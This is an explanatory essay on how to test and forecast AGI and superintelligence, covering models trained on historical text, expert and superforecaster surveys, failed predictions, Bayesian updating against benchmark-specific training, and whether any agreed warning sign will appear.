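Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test, which is to train a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Every open problem is in a sense the same test with a cut-off of today, but it usually comes with a precise question, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. In 1911 nobody had asked whether gravity was the curvature of space and time, so the model would have to find the right question as well as the answer.

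Researchers have begun to build such models. A group at the University of Zurich trained 4-billion-parameter models on texts up to several cut-off years, the earliest being 1913. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. With a few examples in the prompt, it could write some very simple computer programs, though its training texts predate modern computers. Most of these programs were small changes to the examples.

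Michael Hla trained a smaller model on texts from before 1900 and gave it the results of famous later experiments. Some of its answers suggested that light comes in definite amounts of energy, and that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in a small region. These are central ideas of quantum theory and general relativity. But Hla considered the model too small for meaningful reasoning. A reader who already knows the right answer can also easily read it into a vague sentence. None of these models has developed a new theory.

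A fair test is difficult to set up. Old books contain later introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes misdate them. An early version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. There is also very little old text. The largest collection of English books printed before 1700 contains perhaps 2 billion words, about a ten-thousandth of what a modern model is trained on. A model might therefore fail Lerchner's test because it had too little data.

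Testers could avoid vague answers by asking for a number. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. His finished theory gave about twice that, and astronomers confirmed the larger figure in 1919. If a model that had read only the 1911 paper derived the correct value, that would be stronger evidence of intelligence than any guess about "curved space".

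Critics of these tests object that almost every human scientist would fail them too. Thousands of physicists had access to the same information as Einstein in 1911, but only he developed general relativity. If failing to do so made a machine unintelligent, nearly everyone would be unintelligent too. This objection is right about AGI, which has to match only a typical person, but it is much weaker for superintelligence. Human scientists as a group did discover Newtonian mechanics and general relativity, so a system that outperformed large groups of experts at virtually everything should be able to make discoveries of that kind.

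## How uncertain the answers are, and how evidence should change them

A forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive combines three kinds of uncertainty: what the words mean, how fast the technology will develop, and what the existing evidence shows. Published forecasts differ by decades, and differences in definition explain only part of the gap.

### What the forecasts are about

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel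 would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The experts' forecast of AGI by 2050 depends on the assumption. Combining the two answers gives a chance of only about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about 60% by 2065. The experts were also predicting what a panel would agree on rather than what will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report because of a similar confusion, according to the updates to its *Introducing LEAP*. If a forecaster expects a quarter of a panel to choose some description of 2030, that doesn't mean the forecaster thinks the description has a 25% chance of being true.

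The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its milestones on what an AI company would choose. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Until August, the group's members had not agreed whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. According to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the group's forecasts for two more advanced milestones, shown in the table below.

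Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has two questions about general AI. A system counts as "weakly general AI" if it passes a typed Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a set of pronoun puzzles, and learns an old video game. It counts as the "first general AI system" if it passes a longer Turing test, answers questions in many subjects, solves programming problems and assembles a complicated model car. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, but doesn't specify which question they were answering.

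| Forecast | What has to exist | Main condition | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 | Median 2050 (experts) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None | Median October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them alone than the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
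| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No single milestone | None | No date; slower, steady and much faster progress are all plausible up to 2030 |

Different definitions probably explain most of the four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates, but they can't explain the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project's forecast is for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which is more capable than the institute's AGI, yet it expects this more than twenty years earlier. The cost limit and the assumption about slowdowns may account for part of the gap, but the two groups must also disagree about the technology.

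Small changes in the wording of a question can change the forecast. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Other researchers in the same survey were asked when every occupation would be fully automated, which sounds nearly the same, and their answer was 121 years. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers had no real estimate to report. Commenters on the essay suggested, more mildly, that the second group had first dated several easier occupations and then felt they had to put "all occupations" later still.

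### Uncertainty about the technology and the evidence

Differences in growth rates compound. If effective compute grows twentyfold each year rather than fivefold, it will be four times as large after one year and about a million times as large after ten. Genewein and colleagues warn that a median forecast may therefore be of little use for decisions. Suppose half of all experts expect AGI in 2028 and half in 2060. A government that prepared for the median, 2044, would be 16 years too late or 16 years too early.

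Individual experts are also unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore still leave a wide range of dates.

Forecasters can also disagree about what has already happened. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. When the group graded the scenario, it found that real progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, and that AI had sped up research by only 17% of the predicted amount. In November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly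 doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, Lifland and colleagues put the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speedup had been less than 4%.

METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders can't check its estimate properly. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, arguing that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but one of the most influential forecasts of 2026 depends heavily on data that hardly anyone has seen.

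### Predictions that failed in both directions

Some experts have expected advances in AI far too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". More recently, according to TechBullion, Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

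Other experts have underestimated progress. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky also cites Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the 2025 survey by Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. Even if OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result doesn't count, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came within about a year of the survey.

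One such surprise doesn't show that a forecast was bad, because unlikely things do happen. Several surprises in the same direction are better evidence that forecasters underestimated AI, at least in mathematics, though people also remember surprises and forget accurate forecasts. Simon's mistake shows that even people at the centre of the field can overestimate AI.

### When a machine passes the test

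In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists other supposed signs of imminent AGI, including success at Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. Machines have since done these things, and few people concluded that AGI was about to arrive.

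Yudkowsky argues that there is good reason to discount AI's first successes, a practice AI researchers often criticise as moving the goalposts. His reason is that nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task needs, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Deep Blue mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought. AlphaGo was stronger evidence of progress in AI because its designers used more general methods.

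Changing the criterion for intelligence is more likely to be learning if the person changing it can explain what the machine lacks and test that explanation. For example, researchers had proposed Winograd schemas as a better test than Turing's. These are puzzles such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" means. By 2019 the best model scored about 90%. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that models were exploiting associations between words, so they wrote thousands of new puzzles and filtered out those that gave such clues. The best model scored 79% on the new set, compared with 94% for people. The test could have shown that their suspicion was wrong. Later models closed much of the gap.

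People evade the evidence when they keep the same conclusion whatever the machine does. A critic who demands a new test after every success, or a forecaster who postpones AGI a year at a time, does this if they never become less confident. A company does it by lowering its definition of AGI until its own product qualifies.

### How much one result should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a result should change a belief:

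$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result if the system has general ability})}{P(\text{result if it does not})}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has general ability, or odds of 1 to 4. The system then passes a test that 80% of systems with general ability would pass, but only 20% of those without it. A pass is four times as likely if the system has general ability, so the odds are multiplied by four and become 4 to 4, a 50% chance.

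Passing a second test of the same kind is weaker evidence than passing the first if developers may have trained the system specially for such tests. If the results were independent, a second pass would multiply the odds by four again and raise the chance to 80%. But suppose developers specially trained one in seven of the systems that lack general ability, and that these pass 80% of the time while the other six pass 10% of the time. The average pass rate is still 20%. After one pass, however, a system without general ability is quite likely to be a specially trained one, so its chance of passing again is 50%. The second pass is then only 1.6 times as likely if the system has general ability as if it lacks it (0.8 ÷ 0.5), and the belief should rise to 62%.

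| Tests passed | Belief if results are independent | Belief if special training is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 62% |
| 3 | 94% | 63% |

With these numbers, passing more tests of the same kind can never raise the belief above 64%, because special training would produce the same results as general ability. Passing one test of a different kind, where the training wouldn't help, would raise the belief from 62% to 86% if that result were again four times as likely with general ability as without it.

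Anyone who would treat a pass as strong evidence has to count a failure as well. In this example, failing the first test would lower the belief from 20% to about 6%.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo noticed that three ways of predicting an Automated Coder gave almost the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But all three extrapolate recent trends using his own estimates, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the numbers. The agreement is some evidence for the date, but much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups using different data.

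In real cases, the probabilities in the formula are matters of judgment. Much of the dispute over the Riemann proof is about how likely such a result would be from a system that is brilliant at mathematics but not generally intelligent. Musk seems to think this is very unlikely, while LeCun doesn't.

### Announcing too early or noticing too late

If people announce AGI too early, employers may dismiss staff they still need. Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week, calls this the "Klarna Effect", in which companies boast of replacing workers with AI and then quietly rehire. Governments may also rush through bad rules or hold back useful technology, and people may ignore a later, correct warning.

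Noticing too late could be worse, because safety research, laws and international agreements all take years. Yudkowsky repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing now. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make automated AI researchers safe by 2027.

Suppose that failing to prepare for AGI when it is coming would be nine times as bad as preparing when it isn't. Preparation is then worthwhile at any probability above 10%, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. Isidor Rabi made a similar point in 1939. Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%, and Rabi answered that this was not remote if they might die of it. A government can therefore have good reason to prepare for AGI even if it thinks AGI probably won't arrive soon. It would need much stronger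 evidence to let a system run a power grid without human supervision.

### Whether there will be an agreed signal

Yudkowsky argues in his essay that no event before AGI will convince everyone that it is close. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. He thinks the students worried more about looking foolish than about being wrong. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

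Yudkowsky thinks AI has no such alarm, because people can always explain a success away. Leading researchers say they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it, or once their AI seemed intelligent in ways they couldn't explain, but by then it might already exist. A commenter compares this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty just before the one appears.

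That comparison is apt if AGI depends on a sudden discovery, but less so if AGI comes from steady improvement, because a trend can then give some warning. In 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni suggested watching for "canaries", advances such as fully self-driving cars that would come well before human-level AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, objects that this works only if enough time passes between the canaries and AGI. The canaries may also come in the wrong order. For example, AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before it can drive everywhere.

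Events have partly refuted Yudkowsky. He expected people to hesitate to say that AGI was even ten years away until the signs were blatant, but by 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were saying openly that it was close. He was right that there would be no agreement, since expert forecasts still range from 2027 to the second half of the century.

Nick Bostrom made a related point in 2026, after Musk and Altman claimed that the singularity, the point at which AI progress escapes human control or understanding, had arrived. The Week quotes his comparison with an astronaut falling into a black hole, who crosses the point of no return while everything "still seems the same as before". Marcus replied that nobody claiming the singularity had defined it, that people could still switch the systems off, and that there would probably be no "single magic moment". His first point is the strongest,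 because nobody has specified where AI's point of no return would be, whereas physicists can calculate where a black hole's is even if the astronaut feels nothing. Bostrom's comparison is also about losing the ability to turn back, so even if he is right, people could still notice that a system's abilities had passed a chosen level.

### Criteria fixed in advance

People are less able to reinterpret a result if they committed to a prediction before seeing it. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. One chose unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas. Researchers who can't name such a limit for the next two years have little reason to be confident about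 what AI won't do in the next thirty.

For *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what hypothetical test results would imply about future progress. If those results later occur, the forecasters can compare their reactions with their earlier answers. The sample is very small, but the method has people commit in advance to how strongly a result should count as evidence, which is the number that matters most in Bayes' rule.

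Companies have also set thresholds in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes one for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic promised a report on where it stands relative to the threshold, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A threshold like this makes the question harder to ignore, but the company still interprets its own rule and holds most of the evidence. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This is better in that OpenAI doesn't judge its own claim, but a panel also needs a clear definition to apply.

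Fixed criteria can become targets, as benchmarks do, and can turn out to measure the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that people game the exact wording of questions on prediction websites. A sensible rule would use several kinds of evidence, name an independent judge and require reasons for any later change. It would also keep the original verdict on record, so everyone could see what people had expected and why they changed their minds.

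### The limits of reasonable scepticism

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends what he calls responsible scepticism. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, but they doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, become superintelligent shortly afterwards and transform the world within a few years. One of Williams's reasons is that changes this extreme are very rare, so the claim should start with a low probability.

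A sceptic who starts with a low probability should need strong evidence to change their mind, but enough evidence should still change it. Someone who starts at 1% needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to reach 50%. Four independent results, each four times as likely if the claim is true, would be more than enough, because together they are 256 times as likely. Four similar results from mathematics might not be enough, because they may not be independent.

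Williams, however, knows of no decisive argument against a fast transformation, so sceptics have to allow that one might happen, and that possibility should affect what societies do. The best sceptical arguments are also about the speed and scale of change rather than its direction. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who are far more cautious than the AI Futures Project, give AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.
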